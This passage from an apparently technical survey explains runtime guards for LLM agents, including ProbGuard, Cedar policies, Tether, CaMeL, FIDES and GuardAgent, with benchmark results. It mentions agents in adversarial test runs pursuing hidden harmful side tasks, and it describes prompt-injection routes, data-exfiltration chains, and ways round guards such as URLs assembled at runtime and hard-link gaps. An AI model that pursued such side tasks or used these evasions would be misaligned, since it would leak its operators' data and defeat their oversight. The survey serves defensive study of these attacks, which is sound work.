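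Some possible steps may never occur in the recordings. To avoid giving them a probability of zero, ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation of every step that the domain's rules allow. If *n*ᵢ is the number of recorded steps from state *i*, *n*ᵢⱼ the number that led to state *j*, and *k*ᵢ the number of possible next states, the estimate is

(*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ)

A step that never occurred in 30 observations from a state with three possible successors therefore gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3 percent.

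A program then calculates the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state. If this is below a chosen threshold (for example, 0.86 with a threshold of 0.9), ProbGuard intervenes. It can stop the run or add a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning contains the rule, the current state and the risky step, but the agent may ignore it.

In household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, 40.6 percent of unmonitored runs were unsafe. At a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard's warnings reduced this to 14.1 percent. Stopping the run reduced it to 2.6 percent, but the agent then completed only about a tenth of its tasks. ProbGuard isn't transparent in the formal sense, since it also interrupts runs that would have ended well.

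In a driving test, again with Apollo, ProbGuard's warning time and false alarms depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms, and its earliest warning came 15.8 seconds before the violation. At 0.7, its earliest warning came 38.7 seconds before the violation, but it raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

The estimates also have no statistical guarantee. ProbGuard calculates that the household models would need at least 530 recorded runs for its strongest guarantee, which keeps the error within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, but its experiments used 30 runs per task.

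### Rule engines from Amazon and NVIDIA

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made a gate of this kind generally available in March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gate sits in a gateway between agents and their tools, outside the agents' code, so a security team can change the rules without changing the agent. AWS explains that once a customer attaches a set of policies, the gateway blocks everything by default, and each policy allows a specific exception. The gateway checks only the calls that pass through it.

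The policies are written in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user called John may issue refunds, and only of $500 or less. The Cedar rule permits a call to the refund tool if the user's name is John and the amount is below 500.

AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that the gateway uses its list of tools to generate a schema, which describes what policies may refer to. Customers can also describe a rule in plain English. According to AWS's toolkit guide, the service then drafts the Cedar policy, checks it against the schema and flags drafts that are too permissive or too restrictive.

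The refund rule has no running total, so John's agent could issue ten refunds of $499, or $4,990 in total, without breaking it. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) describe both Cedar and NVIDIA's OpenShell, which enforces policies on agents in a sandbox, as relying on stateless allowlists. These are lists of actions that are permitted regardless of what happened earlier. AWS also has monitors that use the history of events, but Sistla and colleagues point out that these don't keep security labels on files, so a policy can trace a leak only over a fixed number of steps.

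The office policy shows what these differences in memory mean in practice:

| Rule engine | Memory of earlier calls | Can it enforce the office policy? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The whole run, through Python functions | Yes, if a function finds the confidential read |
| Progent | None in the rules, but a language model can update them | Only if the model withdraws permission for outside email after the read |
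| Agent-C | The whole run, in the rule language | Yes, by forbidding a confidential read followed by an outside email |
| ProbGuard | Only what the current state records | It can warn of a likely violation if the state records the read |
| Cedar, OpenShell | None | Only through a stricter rule, such as no outside email at all |

### Rules that somebody has to get right

In AWS's refund example, the requirement allows refunds of $500 or less, but the Cedar rule requires an amount below 500, so it wrongly blocks a refund of exactly $500. Agent-C's refund rule is too permissive. The shop requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". It would allow a refund to someone else's gift card unless the refund tool itself checked the owner.

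Language models may not translate policies reliably either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. But results depend heavily on the task. When Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules for the shop, the guarded agent did exactly as well as it did with the rules they wrote themselves.

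Auditing rules after deployment can find some bad ones. Reddy and colleagues examined each of their airline agent's gates separately. The cancellation gate fired 161 times and was right every time, but another gate was right only 5 percent of the time. The agent's overall results had improved, which hid the faulty gate.

Rules also need maintenance as tools change. If the company gives its assistant a new tool for sharing documents, the AgentSpec rule above won't fire, because only the email tool triggers it. Progent and the AWS gateway would block the new tool until a rule allowed it. Employees would soon complain about the block, but the gap in AgentSpec might go unnoticed. ProbGuard needs upkeep too, since an expert has to define the unsafe states and write the code that recognizes them, which took about 200 lines for the household robot.

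### Facts and effects that the arguments do not show

A rule can only use facts that reach the gate. In the example of the $100 transfer, Bob is the user's son, but the user may also have a new colleague called Bob. A gate that receives only the name can't distinguish them. Agent-C handles this with functions that look up facts in the tools' own data, such as how a customer paid for an order. The tools' developers must supply these functions, and Agent-C assumes that no other program changes the data in the meantime.

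Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the user's task. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have spotted them without a list of trusted tools. When they wrote rules by hand, knowing which tools to trust, no attack succeeded.

Code is even harder to check, because the argument of the call is a whole program. One AgentSpec rule searches a program's text for a web address that isn't on an approved list and for a command that outputs the page's content. A program that assembled the address from fragments while running could get past this rule. Wang and colleagues consider the check a sufficient first safeguard and suggest that analyzing how data moves through the program would make it more accurate.

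Even when the text of a command is clear, it doesn't always show what the command will do. In an example by Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential list of servers into the same file, and then uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, so a gate that checks only the command's text has to allow both or block both.

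## Tracking where an agent's data goes

A monitor can tell the two uploads apart only if it has recorded that the server list went into the report between them. A copy command names the file it copies, but an agent can also run a Python script, and the command that starts it doesn't show which files the script will open or which sites it will contact. Running the script would reveal those files and sites, but by then the data may have left the company.

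Information-flow control attaches a label to data and passes the label on wherever the data goes. Dorothy Denning published its mathematical model in 1976.

### Labels and joins

The simplest scheme has two levels, with Public below Sensitive. When a program combines data, the result gets the join of the labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest level that is at least as high as each of them:

Public ⊔ Public = Public

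Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive

A summary of nine public files and one sensitive file is therefore Sensitive.

A label can also be the set of people allowed to read the data (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. The join of the two labels is then the intersection of the two sets.

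Other labels record whether data can be trusted. Trusted is below Untrusted, so a text that mixes a user's request with a stranger's email is Untrusted. A monitor can keep both kinds of label in a pair. The merger plan from the office example would be (Sensitive, Trusted), and the supplier's message (Public, Untrusted). The first label protects against leaks, and the second protects against prompt injection by letting a policy block any important action that an agent chose after reading Untrusted text.

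### Tether: running a command on trial

Tether, which Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in November 2026, applies such labels to agents that work in a terminal. It handles each command in six steps:

1. The command runs in a disposable layer on top of the file system. It can read the real files, but its changes go to a scratch directory.
2. A tracing tool called strace records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file or connect to a network.
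3. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request and records its destination and, where it can read them, its contents.
4. Tether translates the system calls and requests into abstract actions, of which there are eleven kinds. If a process has read one file and then writes to another, Tether counts this as a copy. If the process prints to the terminal, Tether counts this as the agent reading the file, because the output enters the model's context.
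5. A policy engine written in Lean 4 checks each action against the rules and the current labels. If any matching rule denies the action, the engine blocks it, even if other rules allow it.
6. If the engine allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

The proxy decides whether to forward each network request while the command is still running, based on the actions so far. Tether can't take back a request that the proxy has forwarded, even if it later discards the command's file changes.

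Tether keeps a label σ(*f*) for the content of every file *f* and a label *T* for the agent's context. The main updates are:

- **Reading** *f* into the context changes *T* to *T* ⊔ σ(*f*).
- **Writing** from the context to *f* changes σ(*f*) to σ(*f*) ⊔ *T*.
- **Copying** *f* to *g* changes σ(*g*) to σ(*f*) and leaves *T* as it was. (Tether also joins in the label of the destination folder, which is Public here.)

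In the server example, the policy has one rule, which allows an upload only if the file's label is Public. The labels after each command are:

| Command | Decision | Server list | Report | Agent's context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | Sensitive | Public | Public |
| 1. Upload the report | Allow | Sensitive | Public | Public |
| 2. Copy the server list over the report | Allow | Sensitive | Sensitive | Public |
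| 3. Upload the report | Block | Sensitive | Sensitive | Public |

Copying the list over the report is harmless in itself because the data stays on the machine. If the agent first copied the list to a temporary file and then copied that file over the report, the label would carry over to the report and the same rule would block the upload. The agent could still upload a status page copied from a public template.

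Such chains are harder to track for AWS's history-based monitors, which keep no labels on files. Sistla and colleagues show that a rule in the monitors' language, Dogwood, has to spell out each chain of copies. With three kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to four copies takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, none of which matches a chain of five. A single broad rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the server list, but it would also block the status page.

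### How Tether performed

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, one on system administration and one on software engineering. In the adversarial runs, the agent pursued a harmful side task along with its main task.

| Benchmark | Adversarial runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

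Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, and 7 involved contact with undeclared sites. Sistla and colleagues consider these blocks correct under the policy. The other 17 involved commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens every file, including secret ones. Tether then treats the agent as having read the secrets.

For comparison, Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, blocked 91.6 percent of the adversarial runs and 9.7 percent of the harmless ones. With Tether's policy, it blocked 89.2 and 3.5 percent. On LinuxArena, this version blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether did (1.7 percent) and missed only two attacks. But Auto Mode did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, which Tether can observe because it runs the scripts.

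Tether's perfect score covers only "in scope" runs, in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether models. This excludes background processes, database queries, and attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as adding harmful code to a file that the agent is allowed to edit. According to Sistla and colleagues, a language model would have to inspect the content in 28.2 percent of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 percent on LinuxArena. Tether could intercept another 36.3 and 71.5 percent, respectively, by banning background processes and database access, but that policy would also stop an agent whose job is to query a database.

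The false-positive rates may also be lower than they would be in practice. The team tested drafts of the policy on benchmark runs and revised it until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones. They also used each task's description to set its labels and permitted sites. A company writing its first policy would probably see more false blocks.

### What the proofs cover

Some of the Lean proofs concern the policy engine itself. For example, adding a permissive rule can never override a denial, and a blocked action never changes a label. Others establish seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy used in the tests, for runs of any length. One is that data labeled Secret never enters the agent's context if the context contained none at the start. A language model helped write these proofs, but Lean checks every step.

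The proofs start from the abstract actions, so they don't show that Tether correctly translates system calls into those actions. If Tether missed one way of copying a file, the copy would keep too low a label and the engine might allow its upload. The researchers looked for such gaps by generating chains of file operations, carrying them out in many ways and comparing the results with the expected labels. They also had a language-model agent try to get around Tether. The agent's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed the gaps it found. One of those gaps involved hard links, which are additional names for the same file.

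Users therefore have to trust this translation as well as the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the file-system layer, the network proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. The initial labels also have to be right.

Sistla and colleagues mention that tracing with strace also slowed their experiments significantly, but they give no timings. They suggest replacing strace with a faster tracer.

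### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

Tether can't track how data moves inside the language model, so it gives the whole context one label. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, avoids this by keeping outside data away from the model that plans the task. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's 2023 design, in which a privileged model plans the work after reading only the user's request, while a quarantined model reads outside data but can't call tools.

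Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL's interpreter runs it. For the office assistant, the program might be:

```
message = read_message(supplier)
answer = quarantined_model("Answer this", message, price_list)
send_email(supplier, answer)
plan = read_file("merger plan")
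summary = quarantined_model("Summarize this", plan)
send_email(colleague, summary)
```

The hidden text in the supplier's message reaches only the quarantined model. It can make the answer about prices wrong, but it can't add a step to the program that sends an email.

Planted text could still corrupt the data that the program uses. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the CaMeL paper with finding this flaw in his design. If the program asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address in an email, text planted in the email may make the model return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and passes the tags on to any value derived from it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy. Because the address came from an untrusted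 email, the policy can require the user's approval unless the address is already known.

The tags also allow a less restrictive version of the office policy. The summary carries the merger plan's restrictions, but an email booking a table for lunch doesn't, so a policy can keep the summary inside the company and still allow the lunch email.

Since the whole program exists before any tool runs, a model checker can also test it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a finite-state machine and check it against rules, including liveness properties such as "every open incident ticket is eventually closed". If the check fails, the privileged model gets a counterexample and can revise the plan.

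On AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark used to test Progent, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer tasks than an agent without a defense. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o without a defense completed 83.0 percent of harmless tasks. The published figure for CaMeL, which they could not fully reproduce, is 53.6 percent. In an adapted rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks.

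*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The tests used CaMeL without data policies, so the results show only the effect of separating plan from data. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. Models differed widely, and no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. A low attack success rate on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a defense would protect a strong model against better attacks.

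The remaining attacks succeeded when one agent passed instructions to another. The first agent included text from a website in its instructions, and the second agent's privileged model treated that text as part of a trusted request. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded.

On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write the code that processes a tool's result before that result exists, so it needs an exact description of the result's format.

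### FIDES: hiding results from the planner

A plan written in advance doesn't suit every request. If a user asks an assistant to complete the tasks on a to-do list, the next step depends on what the list contains. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which a model chooses one call at a time. It adds labels to the conversation and checks two kinds of policy before a tool runs:

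- An important action may go ahead only if its label is Trusted.
- Data may go only to people who are all allowed to read it.

In an ordinary agent loop, one untrusted email would make the whole conversation Untrusted and block all later important actions. FIDES instead stores the email in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. It does this only when a result would raise the conversation's label, so the model can still read harmless results directly. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model summarize its contents.

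Sometimes the planning model needs information from the hidden data. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of the latest emails contains a meeting request. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns only true or false. FIDES records this true-or-false type in the value's label, and a policy can allow important actions based on such a value even if it is untrusted, because one bit is too small to carry an attacker's instructions. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the meeting's details into another variable, and the planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool.

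Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either, after the researchers manually excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The benefit of hiding data appears in the share of harmless tasks that the agents completed:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
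|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse in travel, where the policies allowed many tools to run in an Untrusted context and the basic agent's performance did not drop. GPT-4o also often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Some other failures were intended, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

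The security result depends on unusually good labels. The researchers marked a data field as Untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't know in advance where attackers will plant their text, so it would have to label more data as Untrusted and accept more blocked actions, or risk missing some attacks.

FIDES can also greatly increase the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) an agent uses. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used, and the FIDES version added 29.6 times as many. FIDES added more because it called the planning model again at every step with the full history.

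FIDES tracks only explicit flows, in which the data itself moves. If an assistant emails a law firm only when the merger plan contains a certain clause, the email reveals something about the plan even without quoting it. No monitor can fully rule out such leaks by watching a single run, as Schneider's argument showed. *SPA* (2026) is stricter and also gives every step inside a branch or loop the label of the data that controls it, so the email to the law firm would be Sensitive. Costa and colleagues chose not to go this far because they expected it to block nearly every public action after an agent had used secret data.

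### When harmless data inherits a label

All of these systems can over-taint, meaning harmless data inherits a restrictive label. Joins never lower a label, so restrictions tend to accumulate during a run. In Tether, if a program reads a secret file and then writes an unrelated log, the log becomes Secret. If the agent prints the server list to its terminal, its context becomes Sensitive. The full policy checks the context's label as well as the file's, so it then blocks all uploads to outside sites, including the upload of the status page copied from a public template.

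Each design limits the problem by labeling smaller pieces of data. Tether labels files separately and lets agents copy them without tainting the context. CaMeL labels each value in the program, and FIDES hides restricted values from the planning model. None of these methods helps when a single value mixes secret and harmless content, such as a summary of the merger plan that mentions only the date of the next meeting.

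Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, investigated how much improving system design could help. They simulated teams of agents without a language model, gave them tasks of up to 20 tool calls, and counted the calls that a restrictive label affected. Restrictive labels spread further when agents passed data through a central coordinator, because the coordinator's label rose too. Direct links between agents reduced this effect, but the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Even with ideal links, labels spread to other calls.

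Somebody therefore has to be able to make exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established kinds. Declassification lets an agent release particular sensitive information, such as the meeting date. Endorsement lets an agent treat particular untrusted data as trusted for a specific purpose, such as following the installation instructions on a software company's website. A person can approve each exception, but Willison warns that people who receive too many requests start approving everything.

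*GIF* (2026) tries to reduce the number of exceptions by labeling individual tokens and estimating how much each one influenced the model's output. If the merger plan had almost no influence on an email, its label doesn't have to block the email. The estimate alone isn't enough to determine whether the email is safe to send, so GIF passes the estimate to another language model for the final decision.

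## GuardAgent: turning written rules into checking code

GIF leaves its final decision to a language model. GuardAgent's language model instead writes a short program for each case, and the program's output determines whether the action goes ahead. In *GuardAgent*, Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) presented it as the first agent that guards other agents, which they call target agents. The operator writes the rules in ordinary English and doesn't have to learn a rule language like AgentSpec's. The paper first appeared in June 2024, and its best-known scores come from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

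### From a request to a verdict

GuardAgent works from four texts: the rules, a description of the target agent, the user's input to that agent, and the agent's output log, which records its reasoning and what it did or proposes to do. Xiang and colleagues illustrate the process with a hospital example. The target agent, EHRAgent, answers questions about patients by writing Python code that searches the hospital's databases. Physicians, nurses and general administrators are each allowed to see different data, and administrators are not allowed to see the "lab" database. An administrator asks EHRAgent for a patient's lab results.

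GuardAgent first searches its memory for similar past cases and adds them to the model's prompt as examples. It measures similarity by edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Because this measure ignores meaning, if a nurse and an administrator ask the same question, their requests count as almost identical even if the rules allow only one of them.

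The model then writes a plan with four steps. For the administrator's request, they are:

1. Identify the type of rule, which is access control with three roles.
2. Identify the user's role and list the databases and columns that administrators may see.
3. List the databases and columns that EHRAgent's code reads.
4. Write code that checks whether administrators may see everything that EHRAgent's code reads.

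Next, the model turns the plan into a program. Its instructions allow it to call only the functions in a toolbox, because otherwise it often calls functions that don't exist. A shortened program for this request could look like this:

```
allowed = {
    "patient": ["uniquepid", "patientunitstayid"],
    "cost": ["uniquepid", "eventtype", "cost"]
}
needed = {
    "patient": ["uniquepid", "patientunitstayid"],
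    "lab": ["patientunitstayid", "labname", "labresult"]
}
denied, reasons = CheckAccess(allowed, needed)
```

CheckAccess looks up each needed database and column in the allowed list. It doesn't find "lab" there, so the program prints "ACCESS DENIED", names the forbidden database and columns, and withholds EHRAgent's answer. If a program crashes, the model receives the error message and can try up to three times to repair the code.

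EHRAgent's log includes the finished answer, so EHRAgent has already searched the databases by the time GuardAgent checks this request. GuardAgent can still keep the answer from the administrator, but if EHRAgent's code had deleted records, the check would have come too late to prevent the deletion. A web agent's log contains the next click the agent proposes, so GuardAgent can block the click before it happens.

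### Hospital questions and web tasks

Xiang and colleagues found no existing benchmark for rules of this kind, so they built two. EICU-AC ("AC" stands for access control) uses ten databases and questions about intensive-care patients from an existing collection, EICU. The researchers kept the questions that EHRAgent with GPT-4 answered correctly, identified the databases and columns each one needed, and paired the questions with the three hospital roles. The guard should deny access in 162 of the resulting 316 examples and grant it in the other 154.

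ChatGPT suggested the permissions (full, limited or no access for each role), and experts from two hospitals, in Ohio and Beijing, checked them. The researchers then changed "limited" to no access for physicians and nurses, to get enough forbidden requests from them, and to full access for administrators. The benchmark can therefore test whether a guard follows rules, but its permissions are not those of a real hospital, and no hospital should adopt them.

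Mind2Web-SC ("safety control") consists of 200 tasks for SeeAct, an agent that clicks and types on websites. Each task comes with an invented user profile, which gives the user's age and whether the user is a member of the shop, for example. There are six rules:

- Only members may shop.
- Unvaccinated users may not book a flight.
- Users without a driver's license may not buy or rent a car.
- Users under 18 may not book a hotel.
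- Only users in certain countries may search for films, music or videos.
- Users under 15 may not apply for jobs.

Half of the examples break a rule. Of the 100 permitted ones, 50 are unrelated to the rules, which makes them easier to judge.

Neither benchmark includes a rule about the order of events, such as the office policy on sending email after reading confidential material. The guard can reach every verdict from a single request and its log.

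### Checking by code and checking by prompt

Xiang and colleagues compared GuardAgent with three alternatives. The first was a prompted model that received the same rules and the same number of examples but gave its verdict without writing code. The second was Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to recognize harmful content. The third had no separate guard and put the rules in the target agent's own prompt. The table shows the results with GPT-4, except for Llama Guard, which uses its own model. The error counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

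| | EICU-AC: accuracy | Misses (of 162) | False blocks (of 154) | Mind2Web-SC: accuracy | Misses (of 100) | False blocks (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 98.7% | 4 | 0 | 90.0% | 20 | 0 |
| Prompted model | 97.5% | 0 | 8 | 82.5% | 35 | 0 |
| Rules in the target agent's prompt | 81.0% | 15 | 45 | 77.5% | 42 | 3 |
| Llama Guard | 50.3% | 157 | 0 | 51.0% | 98 | 0 |

GuardAgent caught 97.5 percent of the violations on the hospital questions in EICU-AC and 80.0 percent on the web tasks in Mind2Web-SC. It was clearly better than the prompted model on the web tasks, but the two differed by only four verdicts on the hospital questions. A hospital worried mainly about leaks might prefer the prompted model, which caught every violation on those questions.

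Code had a larger advantage in explaining the verdicts. GuardAgent named every forbidden database and column in 97.5 percent of the EICU-AC violations, compared with 67.9 percent for the prompted model. Several databases have columns with the same name, and the prompted model often confused them. For example, administrators may see the column "patientunitstayid" in the "patient" database but not in "vitalperiodic". A program that lists the columns under each database avoids this confusion.

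Llama Guard did little better than chance because it checks for content such as violent crime or child exploitation. A question about lab results contains no such content, so Llama Guard approved almost everything.

Putting the rules into EHRAgent's own prompt did the most damage. With GPT-4, the agent answered only 3.2 percent of the permitted questions correctly (5 of 154), although the researchers had selected questions that it could answer. It refused 45 questions. In the remaining 104 cases, it failed to give the right answer, apparently because the long list of permissions interfered with its main task. The effect depended on the agent and the model. SeeAct with GPT-4 still got 71.0 percent of the permitted actions right, and EHRAgent with Llama 3.3 got 59.7 percent of the permitted questions right.

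Xiang and colleagues report that GuardAgent, by contrast, never reduced the target agents' performance. With GPT-4, this agrees with the other results, which show no false blocks. But the Mind2Web-SC figures imply 14 false blocks with Llama 3.1 and 8 with Llama 3.3. Each should have lowered the reported score of 100 percent, because the paper defines that score as the share of permitted actions that the guard allows and the agent gets right.

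### How much the base model matters

The benefit of writing code varied between base models:

| Base model | EICU-AC: GuardAgent | EICU-AC: prompted model | Mind2Web-SC: GuardAgent | Mind2Web-SC: prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 98.4% | 92.1% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.4% | 92.7% | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.1% | 98.4% | 93.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 82.5% |

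GuardAgent did better in all eight comparisons, so its advantage is probably real. But the advantage was two verdicts out of 316 with Llama 3.3 on EICU-AC, and six out of 200 with Llama 3.1 on Mind2Web-SC.

Newer models soon did about as well without generating checking code. In *AGrail*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a simple prompt with the Mind2Web-SC rules. It reached 96.0 percent accuracy with no example and 99.0 percent with one, beating GuardAgent's published result on the harder of the two benchmarks. On EICU-AC, prompted versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 92.1 and 97.9 percent, slightly below GuardAgent. *AGrail* lists the same GuardAgent scores as the original paper, with GPT-4 as the base model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

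*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) also copied GuardAgent's scores from the original paper. Its own system reached 100 percent on EICU-AC with three models, so that benchmark is of little use for comparing guards.

### Which part of the check is deterministic

Xiang and colleagues claim that by running code, GuardAgent can "deterministically follow" the operator's rules. This is true of the final comparison. Let *A* be the set of columns that the user may see and *N* the set that the target agent used. The rule is to grant access only if

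*N* ⊆ *A*

CheckAccess always gives the same answer for the same two sets. But the language model writes both sets into the program, copying *A* from the rules and working out *N* from the log. If it leaves the lab database out of *N*, the program grants access every time it runs. The repair step won't help, because it starts only when a program crashes, and this program runs without an error.

Mind2Web-SC requires more interpretation. The model has to match each task to a rule, and one of the categories, "Other", has no requirements. If the model puts a request for a concert film under "Other", the program will approve it for a user in any country. GPT-4 did much worse on the rule about films, music and videos than on the other five. Xiang and colleagues explain that the rule covers many situations and that details in the requests kept GuardAgent from connecting them to the rule.

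A smaller experiment points to the same weakness. The researchers made up four rules for multiple-choice questions, such as "if the question contains animals, the answer should be B", and asked GuardAgent how many rules each answer broke. With GPT-4, it was right on 74 of 80 questions, compared with 66 for the prompted model. Code is good at preventing mistakes in comparing an answer with a rule, but it couldn't correct the six errors because in each one GuardAgent had already failed to recognize that a rule applied to the question.

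Following a rule literally can also be wrong. In the paper's printed prompt for Mind2Web-SC, the condition for booking a flight is "vaccine == false", the reverse of the intended rule. A program that applied this condition would reject vaccinated travelers and accept unvaccinated ones. GPT-4 still did well on the flight rule, so either the printed prompt contains a typo or the model wrote code for the intended rule anyway.

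With AgentSpec or Agent-C, a person can review a rule once and reuse it for every later call. GuardAgent writes a new program for each request, including a new copy of the user's permissions, so nobody can review the programs in advance. Keeping the permissions in a fixed file would remove one source of error. VeriGuard goes further by proving properties of the checking code before the agent runs, but Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a language model still has to extract the facts that the code checks.

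Enforcing the hospital rules doesn't require a language model. An ordinary database can store the three roles' permissions and reject an administrator's query to "lab" before it returns any data. GuardAgent is more useful where applying a rule requires understanding the request, as on Mind2Web-SC, but the version with GPT-4 missed a fifth of the violations there.

### Rules and functions prepared in advance

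The toolbox in the main tests contained two functions, one for each benchmark. CheckAccess compares lists of databases and columns, and CheckRules compares a user's profile with the requirements for an action. The researchers also wrote the first examples in GuardAgent's memory by hand, one for EICU-AC and three for Mind2Web-SC. Miculicich and colleagues object that this structure is tailored to the two benchmarks. Luo and colleagues argue that GuardAgent depends on rules people specify for a particular task and may not work well when tasks change.

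Xiang and colleagues also tested GuardAgent on EICU-AC without its toolbox of functions and its memory of code examples. GPT-4 then had to write its own functions, and accuracy fell from 98.7 to 90.8 percent. The main problem was that 29 of the 316 programs crashed, and the repair step fixed only nine of them. Every program had run at the first attempt when the toolbox and memory were available. The scoring counts a denial only if the denial message appears, so a crash on a forbidden request counts as a miss. A company that used GuardAgent would have to decide whether to block or allow an action when the checking program fails.

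An accuracy of 90.8 percent is still respectable for a guard without prepared functions. However, the planning step apparently kept its hand-written example of how to break down this type of rule, so the result doesn't show how GuardAgent would handle a type of rule for which nobody had prepared anything.

The choice of examples from memory seems to have mattered less. When GuardAgent retrieved the least similar cases instead of the most similar, its accuracy on EICU-AC fell only from 98.7 to 98.1 percent. For Mind2Web-SC, the paper reports a larger drop, from 90.0 to 84.0 percent. But it also reports that GuardAgent caught 79 percent of violations with no false blocks. If those figures are correct, its accuracy was 89.5 percent and the drop was half a percentage point.

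### Results on other benchmarks

An actual re-test came from Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, who ran GuardAgent on their own benchmark and three others. Their benchmark has 1,080 rules and covers web agents in six environments, including a shop and an online map. To produce violations, the researchers attacked the web agent in two ways, by planting misleading examples in its memory and by manipulating the web pages it visited. They compared GuardAgent with a single prompt that gave GPT-4o the complete policy:

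| Test | GuardAgent: accuracy | Single prompt: accuracy | GuardAgent: false blocks | Single prompt: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent-Bench, attacks on the agent's memory | 81.4% | 73.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| ShieldAgent-Bench, attacks through web pages | 84.8% | 75.8% | 10.7% | 6.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, web tasks with simple safety rules | 84.0% | 74.1% | 6.6% | 4.2% |
| VWA-Adv, attacks on agents that use images of web pages | 89.9% | 90.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
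| AgentHarm, harmful requests to general agents | 78.4% | 76.9% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

GuardAgent was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the prompt in the first three tests and about equal to it in the other two. The bigger change from its original results was an increase in false blocks. With GPT-4, it had blocked none of the 254 permitted requests on EICU-AC and Mind2Web-SC, but on ShieldAgent-Bench it wrongly flagged at least 10% of safe runs.

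It also had more trouble identifying which rules an agent had broken, because a set of more than a thousand rules is much harder to search than a list of six. On ShieldAgent-Bench it found 55.9 percent of the violated rules after attacks on the agent's memory and 70.0 percent after attacks through web pages. The single prompt found 31.5 percent in both cases.

Chen and colleagues chose how to set up GuardAgent, and they were promoting a competing system, which scored higher in every test. But Bo Li co-wrote both papers, so they are less likely to have misunderstood how GuardAgent works.

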